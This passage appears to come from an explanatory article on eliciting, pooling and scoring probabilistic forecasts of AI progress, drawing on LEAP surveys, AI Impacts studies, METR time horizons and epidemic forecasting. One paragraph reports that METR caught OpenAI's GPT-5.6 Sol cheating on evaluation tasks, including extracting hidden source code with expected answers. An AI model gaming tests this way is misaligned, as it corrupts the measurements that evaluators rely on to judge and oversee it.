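Once the outcome is known, the institute scores each quantile with the *pinball loss*. If a forecaster reports q as the quantile at level τ, every unit by which the outcome exceeds q adds τ to the loss, and every unit by which it falls short of q adds 1 − τ. For the 25th percentile, reporting too high adds three times as much per unit as reporting too low. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by reporting the value that the outcome is three times as likely to exceed as to fall below, which is the 25th percentile.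 For example, invented quartiles of 2.5, 3.4 and 5 hours and an outcome of 6 hours give losses of 0.25 × 3.5, 0.5 × 2.6 and 0.75 × 1, or about 2.9 in total. Averaging the loss over all levels between 0 and 1 and doubling the result would give the CRPS, so the institute's score is a coarse version of it. Murphy and colleagues note that the incentive to be honest may fail if the institute gives large prizes to the top performers, because extreme forecasts then become more attractive.

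Three quartiles leave half of the probability outside the outer two. To fill it in, the institute fits a beta distribution if the quantity has both a floor and a ceiling, as a benchmark score does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit. The tails then depend mostly on the analyst's choice of distribution. Suppose someone's outer quartiles for the time horizon are one doubling below and one doubling above the median. A normal distribution in doublings can match all three quartiles, and so can a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The 95th percentile is 5.4 times the median with the normal distribution and 10 times the median with the Laplace.

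The institute then pools the panel by mixing the fitted distributions, which is like picking a panelist at random and drawing an outcome from that person's distribution. The variance of the mixture is the average variance within individual forecasts plus the variance between their means. When experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, uncertainty within forecasts accounted for 53% of the variance and disagreement for 47%. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6% of work hours. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, but that range measures only disagreement and would have zero width if everyone gave the same median, however unsure they were.

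Some organisers average the quantiles instead, which mostly ignores disagreement between forecasters. If two forecasters have normal distributions centred on 2 and 4 doublings, each with a standard deviation of 1, averaging their quantiles gives a distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Mixing the distributions gives the same centre but a standard deviation of about 1.4. The wider distribution isn't always better, since Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one.

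Mixing can also produce dependence between dates that no panelist stated. Someone with a high forecast for 2025 probably has a high one for 2030 too, so a high outcome in 2025 is evidence that the optimists are right about 2030. In the work-hours question, disagreement made up 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030. If every expert treated the two dates as independent, but their means for the two dates were perfectly correlated across the panel, the correlation between the dates in the pooled forecast would still be √(0.35 × 0.47), or about 0.4. Mixing each date separately discards this correlation, but anyone with the individual answers can recover it. The correlation reflects how experts differ from each other, which may have little to do with how persistent any one of them expects progress to be.

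### Fixing the level

LEAP panelists also forecast dates. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, they predicted when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first each be valued at $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

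When asking for a date, the organiser has to allow for the answer "never". In Wave 8, in spring 2026, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition was roughly AI that does almost all non-physical work better than strong professionals, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the expert medians as 80% for the probability and 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the three quartiles of the date. Because the dates assume that the event happens, a single forecaster with these answers would see only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

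Another drawback of date questions is that they can stay open for decades, while a level question closes on a known day. But date questions require less precise measurement. When METR's results above 16 hours were unreliable, it couldn't have reliably measured a record set by a much stronger model, but it could still have established that the record was above 8 hours.

### One belief, two answers

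AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It gave half the respondents a set of years and asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each one. It gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the year by which AI would have each probability of reaching the milestone. Fixed years systematically produce later forecasts, whereas the two halves would produce roughly the same curve if the form of the question made no difference.

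*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from the 2023 survey. One milestone was when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What the survey fixed | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Probabilities | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years, 90% within 50 years |

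The waiting time for a 50% chance is 20 years with one form of the question and 40 with the other. The answers also differed for a narrower milestone, automating the work of a retail salesperson. When asked for probabilities at fixed years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, but when asked for years at fixed probabilities, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

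It's unclear which form better reflects what the researchers believe. The years in the question may suggest a plausible range, so that someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years feels that 90% within 20 years would be extreme. But fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% may also influence answers, since they prompt people to name a date for near-certainty.

The description of the milestone affected forecasts even more than the form of the question did. Some respondents forecast when machines could carry out any occupation, rather than every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet with fixed probabilities the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years for occupations and 20 for tasks. The two forms agreed better for occupations, at least in the early part of the curve. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within 40 years in one form and within 50 in the other. A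 fixed level on a benchmark is much less open to interpretation, which is a good reason to prefer it when a suitable benchmark exists.

AI Impacts combined the two halves by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaging the resulting probabilities for each year. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Even so, Adamczewski found that using curves that fit every answer exactly hardly changed the aggregate, while replacing the mean with the median changed it a lot. LEAP also fits distributions with only two parameters, the beta and the gamma.

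Averaging the years wouldn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. For the 90% date of the every-task milestone, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 457,000 years. Medians don't have this problem, and Adamczewski points out that the median of the probabilities at each year and the median of the years at each probability give the same curve.

### Checking the time-horizon forecasts

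The Wave 8 survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered METR's 80% time horizon in both forms. Panelists forecast the record at the end of 2026 and the date on which AI would manage 8-hour software tasks with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so readers can calculate the growth rates that the median forecasts imply.

| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time until then | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time from 2027 |
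|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

In the experts' forecasts, the record rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which is log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings. The next 1.23 doublings, from 3.4 to 8 hours, take three to four years, depending on whether the record reaches 8 hours at the start or the end of 2030. If the pace of 2026 continued, the record would pass 8 hours in about September 2027.

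A single forecaster's answers about levels and dates can be checked against each other exactly. Someone whose median is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and whose median date for 8 hours is in 2030, has a median curve that passes through both points and bends sharply between them. This doesn't break any rule of probability, since the curve still rises. But if that person also believes in steady exponential growth, at least one of the three views must change.

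The conversion between levels and dates still works for a panel. If the same coherent people answer both questions, the number whose median level for a given day is at least 8 hours equals the number whose median date for 8 hours is that day or earlier. But the panel's growth rate may not reflect what its members expect, because the panel's median curve may not resemble any panelist's. For example, three panelists might all start from 1.5 hours. One expects a doubling every 5 months forever, another expects a doubling every 30 months forever, and the third expects a slowdown, with 3.4 hours in December 2026 and 8 hours in 2030. The panel medians are then 3.4 hours and 2030, although two of the three expect no slowdown.

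A majority of the panel put the 2026 level at 3.4 hours or more, and a majority put the 8-hour date in 2030 or later. Two majorities always overlap, so at least one panelist must expect both, assuming an odd number of equally weighted panelists who answered coherently. The real number was probably far higher, since it would be strange if almost all the experts expected either very fast or very slow progress. The published medians don't show how many expected both, but the institute could find out by calculating each panelist's two growth rates.

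The bend has several possible causes. Some panelists may really have expected progress to slow. In Wave 4, some attributed the boom in data centres to a bubble, and a bubble that burst after 2026 would slow progress. METR, however, reported on its time-horizon page that it had seen no evidence of growth slowing. Other panelists may have raised the 1.5-hour starting value by a comfortable amount for December and then chosen a round year for 8 hours, without comparing the two answers. The wording may also have contributed. The institute describes the second question as covering tasks that take "8 hours or more", and a literal reader might think this includes tasks of several weeks, a much higher bar than a time horizon of 8 hours.

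The AI Impacts effect probably doesn't explain the bend. In those surveys, people asked to name dates gave earlier forecasts than people asked about fixed years. If LEAP panelists behaved similarly, their 8-hour date would be too early relative to their December forecast, and the bend in their underlying beliefs would be even sharper.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was more than double the previous record and about 10% below the experts' median forecast for December 2026.

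The next strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was harder to measure. METR (2026) began measuring Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Questions about the time horizon now need a rule for such runs, because whether they count as successes or failures can change the record.

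Faisal reports that the best models in November had a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, and the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of about seven (as in the invented example in the first section), the 80% horizon would be about six hours. If it refers to 80% success, the record passed 8 hours at least three years before the experts' median date. Either way, the reported horizon is well above what all three groups expected for December. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", so the exact level may remain disputed.

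### A share of votes or a probability

In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Each description combined many outcomes, from novels and medical research to household robots. A probability for a whole description would therefore be a joint forecast of many abilities, though not of many dates.

The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

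The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake and explains why the two numbers differ. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer under squared error, which the institute uses for questions of this type. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median share, 20%. Neither answer is the expert's 23% probability of rapid progress.

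It's also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The descriptions were several pages long, and at least one respondent later admitted misreading the task. If most people gave their own probability of each scenario, the original report may have been roughly right by accident, but there's no way to check whether they did.

The institute corrected the paper after the criticism. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now reports that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, uses the same wording. But the institute defended asking about the panel's vote, which can be scored, instead of "rapid progress", which can't be because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that a panelist who will call any outcome "rapid" can still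 give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the paper's main findings, each of which had other support, and titotal accepted this.

These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario, then the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of panelists who would choose it if it happened. The institute could score the last two, and the first would show what people believe about AI.

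Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, though the two descriptions don't match exactly. People who think all three scenarios are too fast (or too slow) can only choose the nearest one.

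Another LEAP result is easy to misread in the same way. The paper reports that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by 2030, meaning that each of them gave a median score of at least 90%. If every expert had given saturation a 40% chance, the reported figure would have been zero.

### Several dates side by side

Metaculus lets users forecast several dates together in a *question group*, such as the same benchmark question for the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. Forecasters enter a separate distribution for each date on one page, and the site can plot the crowd's medians and ranges as a fan chart. Seeing the dates together makes it easier to spot a median that falls or a range that narrows when it should widen. But Metaculus scores each question in a group separately, using a form of the log score, so forecasters A and B from the previous section would get the same scores.

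Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) tested how well people forecast with a similar interface in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. They built a web application in which volunteers forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Volunteers chose a type of distribution, log-normal by default, and set its median and width by adjusting a chart or typing numbers. The application showed past data, and its default forecast repeated the latest value. Over 21 weeks from October 2020, 32 people took part, but most dropped out after one submission, and the median combined forecast included only six people's predictions.

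This small crowd beat the professional models on cases. Bosse and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of the other teams' models, using the weighted interval score, which is essentially the pinball loss over 23 quantiles. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 0.89 times the ensemble's, while the score of an epidemic model that extended the current growth rate was 1.40 times the ensemble's. The volunteers adapted fastest when cases peaked in November, possibly because they knew about Germany's new restrictions. For deaths, the crowd did worse than the ensemble, with a ratio of 1.26. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which models can estimate better than people can.

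The volunteers' ranges for cases were much too narrow, especially at longer horizons. Their combined 90% intervals contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and only 38% four weeks ahead, and their 50% intervals contained 36% and 5%. Pooling may explain part of this, because Bosse and colleagues averaged the volunteers' quantiles, which left out most of their disagreement. But the ranges also hardly widened as the horizon grew. On a logarithmic scale, a forecaster who is unsure only about a constant growth rate should be about four times as uncertain four weeks ahead as one week ahead. If the uncertainty instead comes from independent surprises each week, the factor should be about two.

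Bosse and colleagues propose asking people for an epidemic's future growth rate and using a model to calculate case numbers. Errors in the growth rate would then accumulate, and the forecast ranges would widen without anyone having to set each one. For METR's time horizon, the equivalent would be to ask for doubling times.

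## Asking people for whole curves

Asking people for doubling times is one way to get a whole curve without asking about every date. Having them draw the curve is more direct. Organisers can also ask how results on different dates depend on each other, or ask for a computer program that generates the curve.

### One drawing per person

In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (2017), Farrow, Brooks and colleagues had volunteers draw the course of the US flu season on a website called Epicast. Each week, volunteers saw what share of patients had shown flu-like symptoms so far, with the curves of past seasons in the background. They then dragged the line to the end of the season, for the whole country and for as many of its ten regions as they liked. They didn't see each other's curves. The site collected 5,487 curves from 48 people in 2014–2015 and 3,833 from 23 people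 the following season. But an average of only 16 people took part each week in the first season and 12 in the second, and Farrow and colleagues suspect that many dropped out because the task was tedious.

Each person drew only one curve per region per week, so the researchers had to build a probability distribution from the differences between people. They measured the quantity of interest, such as the height of the peak, on every curve. The forecast was a Student's t distribution (a bell shape with heavier tails) centred on the median of those values, with the standard deviation across people as its scale and the number of participants as its degrees of freedom. For example, if five people drew peaks of 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 7%, the forecast would be centred on 4% with a scale of 1.5 percentage points, giving an 80% chance that the peak falls between about 1.8% and 6.2%. Measuring the peak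 on each curve before combining them avoids the understatement of peaks that Juul and colleagues found in daily percentiles.

The medians did well as single-number predictions. Across all targets, they were closer to the truth more often than each of four statistical systems and all but one of the regular participants. The distributions had mixed results on the log score. Epicast matched or beat the statistical systems when forecasting one to four weeks ahead, but the statistical systems almost always beat Epicast on the timing and height of the peak. Epicast was still among the winners of the US government's flu forecasting contest in both seasons.

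This method's main weakness is that it uses disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. Suppose 50 people all share the beliefs of forecaster A from earlier, who expects two doublings a year but is quite unsure of the rate. If each draws a best guess, all 50 lines are the same and the combined forecast has no width. Farrow and colleagues recognised this problem but worried that asking people how confident they were would complicate the website.

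Epicast also worked less well on an unfamiliar event. In 2014, twelve experts began drawing curves of cumulative cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to the Americas. More than half of the combined predictions made ten weeks ahead were off by over 50%. Farrow and colleagues conclude that the method is best suited to events that happen regularly and have many past curves to learn from, but AI progress has only one past curve.

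### Fifty drawings by one person

People can show their uncertainty by drawing many curves. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (2025), the blogger dynomight did this for METR's time horizons at 80% success. AI 2027, a widely read scenario, had used a mathematical model to forecast when these horizons would reach lengths such as a year. Dynomight thought the mathematics added little, because the model was basically forecasting how fast one line on a graph would rise. Dynomight instead scribbled 50 lines on the graph, each a plausible future, and counted how many had crossed a given level by a given year.

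| Time horizon | Lines that reach it by 2050 | Median | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 2032.3 | 2028.7 | 2039.3 |
| 1 year | 88% | 2034.8 | 2029.5 | 2041.4 |
| 10 years | 54% | 2037.7 | 2029.2 | 2045.0 |

The 10th percentile date for reaching ten years is earlier than the one for reaching one year, even though a rising line must reach one year first. The percentiles must cover only the lines that reach each level, because a level that only 54% of the lines reach by 2050 couldn't otherwise have a 90th percentile of 2045. The ten-year percentiles are therefore based on 27 lines and the one-year percentiles on 44. If all 50 lines are counted, the median date for reaching ten years is some time after 2045, not 2037.7. As with the LEAP question about artificial general intelligence, dates that assume the event will happen look too early.

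Fifty lines are also a small sample. Even if they were random draws from someone's beliefs, an event the person considers 10% likely would typically appear in 6% to 14% of them.

The lines may be too slow. Faisal's report may imply that the 80% horizon was about six hours in November 2026. If so, and if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2028, earlier than in at least 90% of the lines that reach that length. The person who drew the lines has since agreed that the lines understate the chance of acceleration.

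Readers questioned whether drawing adds anything. One argued that people who scribble must already have probabilities in mind, such as 10% for a sharp acceleration, 20% for a mild one, 40% for the current trend, 20% for a mild slowdown and 10% for a halt. On this view, drawing turns the probabilities into lines and counting the lines turns them back, losing some information along the way. The reply was that it's much easier to imagine one possible future than to say how likely the horizon is to reach some level by some date, and that nobody can write down a distribution over whole curves. The critic couldn't see how to pick a future at random without stating the probabilities first. People may differ in which method they find easier. An experiment could test how much the method matters by having half of a group draw lines and the other half state probabilities, much as AI Impacts split its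 respondents between two forms of question.

People may also spread their lines evenly over everything that could happen. Someone who is nearly certain of fast progress should draw dozens of almost identical steep lines, but this feels silly after the first one. The interface used for the 50 lines showed only one at a time, so that earlier lines wouldn't influence later ones. That probably helps, but a reader who tried the tool kept thinking about the earlier lines.

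A few direct questions can correct for uneven drawing. Suppose five of the 50 lines someone draws pass one month by September 2028, which implies a 10% chance, but the person says 20% when asked directly. An analyst can give those five lines a weight of 4% each and the other 45 about 1.8% each. The forecast then matches the direct answer while keeping the shapes the person drew.

### Extending exponential growth by eye

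People who extend a curve by eye tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or graphs. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the answers to be less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't improve the answers.

A logarithmic axis helps people extend exponential trends more accurately, but many people can't read one. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends, either by pointing at the graph or by giving a number. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. The error was smaller with a logarithmic axis and among people who knew more mathematics.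 In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) asked the public a basic question about a graph of deaths. About 84% answered correctly when the axis was linear and 41% when it was logarithmic.

On a logarithmic axis, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, which people extend well. If the doubling time shortens, the curve bends upwards even on that axis, and the same bias may return. This matters for AI because the doubling time has fallen from about seven months in METR's original analysis to about 3.6 months in Faisal's report.

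The bias, at least in its simplest form, doesn't explain the bend in the LEAP experts' forecasts. A straight line in hours from 1.5 in April 2026 through the experts' 3.4 in December would reach 8 hours in about September 2028. The experts' median date was 2030, so they expected slower than linear growth.

### Asking for the growth rate

If people are bad at drawing growth, organisers can ask how fast the quantity will grow and have a computer draw the curve. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues tested this idea in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), having proposed it after their study in Germany and Poland. Between May and August 2021, 90 people forecast British cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, most of them only once. They could forecast the numbers directly, forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), or do both.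 The web application showed a model's estimate of the reproduction number as a starting point, and a simulation converted people's forecasts of it into cases and then into deaths.

The table gives the scores of forecasts made two weeks ahead, divided by the score of an ensemble of forecasts (mostly from computer models) submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. A value below 1 means the forecasts scored better than the ensemble.

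| What people forecast | Cases, log scale | Cases, raw numbers | Deaths, log scale | Deaths, raw numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and deaths directly | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Reproduction number | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.10 |

For cases, which method looks better depends on the scoring scale. Forecasts made through the reproduction number were often too high around the July peak, when a given percentage error meant the most cases. For deaths, these forecasts were clearly worse. The simulation held the share of cases that end in death at its level from the previous four weeks, while vaccination and a younger mix of patients were changing it. People could not adjust this share or see the deaths that their answers implied.

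Forecasters could preview the resulting case curve, which makes the result for cases hard to interpret. Some may have adjusted the reproduction number until the curve looked right, which would amount to forecasting cases directly. The study also covered only 13 weeks, and its authors made 22% of the forecasts. Forecasts from all the methods, including the ensemble, were too low while cases were rising and too high just after the peak, so human misjudgement of exponential growth can't be the whole explanation for the errors.

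The simulation needed complete paths for the reproduction number, but people had given a separate distribution for each week. Bosse and colleagues drew 1,000 values from each distribution, sorted them, and joined the lowest values into one path, the second-lowest into another, and so on. Forecaster A's paths are produced by the same shared-rank method. Bosse and colleagues think having to construct paths this way probably made the forecasts worse.

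The way the values are joined across dates affects the fan chart if they are growth rates but not if they are levels, because each level depends on all the growth so far. Suppose someone expects one doubling per quarter, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. After a year the median is four doublings, or 16 times the starting level. If the quarters are independent, the standard deviation is one doubling and the 90th percentile is 39 times the starting level. If growth falls at the same percentile in every quarter, the standard deviation is two doublings and the 90th percentile is 95 times the starting level. An organiser who asks for growth rates therefore also has to ask how persistent they are, even to get the forecast for a single date right.

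For AI, one advantage of asking for growth rates is that a forecast record can't fall unless someone gives a negative rate. But the result for deaths is a reason to be wary of long chains of calculation. For example, if people forecast training computation and a program converted it into capability using today's scaling curve, the capability forecast would leave out improvements in methods.

### One point and a shape

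Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive. They may need the whole survival curve S(t), the share of patients still alive at time t, to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. Like a record curve, a survival curve can move in only one direction. *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on this problem for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.

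The equivalent of a growth rate here is the *hazard*, roughly the risk that someone who is still alive will die in the next year. If 50 of 100 patients are alive after one year and 25 after two, the hazard is constant even though the curve is flattening. If none are alive after two years, the hazard has risen even though the curve is a straight line.

Oakley and colleagues advise against asking for survival at several dates by default. After giving one value, experts may choose the next just to make the curve look smooth, which adds no medical knowledge. It's usually better to ask about a single date, late enough that plausible statistical models disagree but not so late that almost all the patients have died. Experts first give the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, and then the quartiles. They then check whether they would rather bet on one of the four resulting intervals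 than on another. They separately discuss why the hazard might rise or fall. Analysts then reject any statistical model that conflicts with the experts' views on the hazard or with their distribution for the chosen date.

An optional test compares these two kinds of answers. Analysts calculate a 95% interval for survival on the chosen date, assuming the hazard stays constant from late in the trial onwards. In one invented example, the interval is 6% to 21%. An expert whose highest plausible value is 30% should either believe that the hazard could fall or lower that value. An expert with a range of 8% to 15% gets no feedback, because a value inside the interval could result from either a constant or a changing hazard. Experts give their numbers before they see the interval so it doesn't influence them.

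The same test would work for time horizons, with a constant doubling time in place of a constant hazard. If the record kept growing at the pace the LEAP experts' median forecasts implied for 2026, it would be about 37 hours at the end of 2028. Someone who gave 2030 as the median date for 8 hours would see that their answer implies a sharp slowdown, and could then confirm or change it.

There's little evidence on how accurate such survival forecasts are. Oakley and colleagues have run seven of these exercises, but they consider it effectively impossible to say which distribution would be correct given what the experts know. Their literature review found only six studies that used structured methods to obtain long-term survival forecasts, each with one to nine experts.

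### Asking how the dates go together

If a forecaster has already given a distribution for each date, only the dependence between dates is missing. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) points out that with a normal copula, the correlations between pairs of quantities are enough to complete the forecast. Five dates have 10 such correlations, and twelve have 66. The first-order autoregressive method needs only one number, the correlation between neighbouring dates.

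Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, ran two experiments on six ways of asking people about dependence, including asking for the correlation itself, for the strength of the relationship, and for various conditional and joint probabilities. Asking for the correlation gave the most accurate answers. People also found it easier, and their answers varied less. Experience with the quantities and training in the method each helped somewhat. Averaging several answers also helps, and *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that adding people generally improves accuracy much more than adding ways of asking the same person.

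Other evidence favours conditional questions. In a psychology experiment with pairs of two-digit numbers, people were poor at judging how strongly the numbers were related but, by some measures, good at predicting one from the other.

A conditional question about AI could be "If the level after one year is 3 doublings, what is your median for year 3?" In the fan chart that A and B share, 3 doublings is one standard deviation above the year 1 mean. The year 3 forecast has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, so a forecaster who uses a normal copula with a correlation of r between years 1 and 3 should answer 6 + 3r. An answer of 8.4 implies r = 0.8.

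A slow start is worth asking about too. If the level after one year is only 1 doubling, the same correlation gives a year 3 median of 3.6. Someone who answers 5 thinks slow starts are less likely to last than fast ones, and no single correlation can express that belief.

*Concordance questions* are another option. Ramousse, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, asked five experts to imagine two randomly chosen buildings, one with a newer ventilation unit than the other. How likely is it that the building with the newer unit also has the fans in better condition? For AI, forecasters would imagine two futures drawn at random from those they consider possible. If the record is higher in one of them at the end of 2027, how likely is it to be higher in the same one at the end of 2028? With a normal copula, an answer of p converts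 into a correlation of

ρ = sin( π(p − ½) )

An answer of 50% gives a correlation of zero, and 85% gives 0.89, close to the value of 0.9 used in the earlier example.

Three of the five experts had difficulty with the concordance questions. They gave some very high correlations and had to revise their answers several times because the answers were mathematically impossible together. The same can happen with correlations between dates. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.9, for instance, years 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62. On test questions about rainfall at three Dutch weather stations, two of these three experts gave correlations that were too high. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues (2017) asked a small group of experts for distributions for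 the correlation itself, then used a concordance question only as feedback.

Correlations are harder to judge for AI than for ventilation units. An engineer has seen many units, but there will be only one pair of AI records for 2027 and 2028, so forecasters can't learn the correlation between the two from experience. They have to derive it from their views about what drives progress.

Weighted scenarios express such views more directly. The critic's five scenarios for AI progress had probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Suppose they mean 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0 doublings a year, and that growth in any one year varies around the scenario's rate with a standard deviation of one doubling (ignoring that a record can't fall). If the first year brings 4 doublings, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the two fastest scenarios from 30% to 49%, and expected growth in the second year rises from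 2.9 to 3.6 doublings. The forecaster has specified how to update without having to think about a correlation.

However, the result is only as good as the list of scenarios. In this example, every scenario has a constant average rate, so a fast year always raises the forecast for the next one. Someone who believes a fast year uses up scarce chips and makes the next year slower would need to add a scenario in which that happens.

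### Submitting a program

Forecasters can also submit a computer program that produces the forecast. Supporters of this idea call the program a *scorable function*, because a forecasting site can run it for any date and score the result. The program might be a few lines of code that take a date and return a probability distribution for the record on that date. The site could then plot the forecast for every month until 2035, and other people could read the code to see the forecaster's assumptions.

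A program like that still gives only marginal distributions, so A and B could submit the same code. To include dependence, the program must either return whole sample paths or accept earlier results as an input. If it accepts earlier results, the site can draw a value for year 1, feed that value back in, draw a value for year 2, and continue until it has a path.

Critics object that few forecasters, even those who can program, think in functions. One gave the example of someone who expects life expectancy to follow its 20-year trend until a cure for cancer arrives around 2030, then to jump by three years in rich countries and, two years later, by a year and a half in poorer ones. This view is easier to put in a sentence than in code, but the sentence can't be scored because it gives no probability for the cure and no range for its date or effect. The forecaster would have to supply these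 in any format, and an AI model can then write the code. Supporters also argue that a simple trend with the right amount of uncertainty provides most of the benefit.

The translation into code can go wrong without the forecaster noticing. A good safeguard would be to show the forecaster a few dozen sample paths from the finished program and ask whether they look plausible. This is less work than scribbling, since it's easier to reject an absurd curve than to draw 50 sensible ones.

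One of the idea's developers has since become much less enthusiastic about it because of progress in language models. People will probably ask a model for a forecast when they need one, and the model will do most of the forecasting work at that point. In that case, it may make more sense to treat the model itself as the scorable function and rate how well it forecasts. Code would then be just one form its answers could take.

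## Producing curve forecasts from models

A program that generates sample paths needs a model of how the quantity grows. Often this is a curve fitted to past results, such as a straight line through time horizons on a log scale. A fitted curve is only one trajectory, so to produce a probabilistic forecast, the program has to repeatedly vary everything the fit leaves uncertain and keep each resulting curve.

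### From one line to a thousand paths

Suppose a new model's time horizon, in doublings, is h(t) = a + b·t + e. Here t is the number of years from now, a is today's level, b is the growth rate, and e is the amount by which that particular model beats or misses the trend. A simulation then has four steps:

1. Draw a level a and a growth rate b that are consistent with past results.
2. Draw a separate e for each future model.
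3. Calculate h at every release date and, for a record curve, take the running maximum.
4. Repeat a thousand times.

The first step has to draw a and b as a pair. Steeper lines through the same past data usually have a higher level today, so drawing a and b separately makes the fan chart too narrow. Suitable pairs can come from the *bootstrap*, which refits the line to many random resamples of the data, or from Bayesian estimation, described below.

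Uncertainty about the growth rate makes a path's values at different dates correlated. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Over two years, these rates multiply the horizon by about 42, 15 and 11. A path with the fastest rate is ahead in every year, much like the paths of forecaster A.

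The scatter between models, by contrast, is almost independent from year to year. If one model happens to be unusually good at METR's tasks, that is little evidence about a model released two years later by another company. Suppose the growth rate has a standard deviation of half a doubling per year and the scatter has one of half a doubling. The correlation between single models released in years 1 and 2 is then 0.63, but between years 4 and 5 it is 0.95, because by then the growth rate accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

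On a record curve, though, scatter creates some dependence. If a model is one doubling above a trend of two doublings a year, the trend takes six months to reach that level, and the record may stay flat until then.

Leaving out the scatter is a bad idea even when it hardly affects the width of the fan chart. Without it, every path is smooth, and two exact observations determine the whole line. Any later result off that line then has zero probability and an infinite log score.

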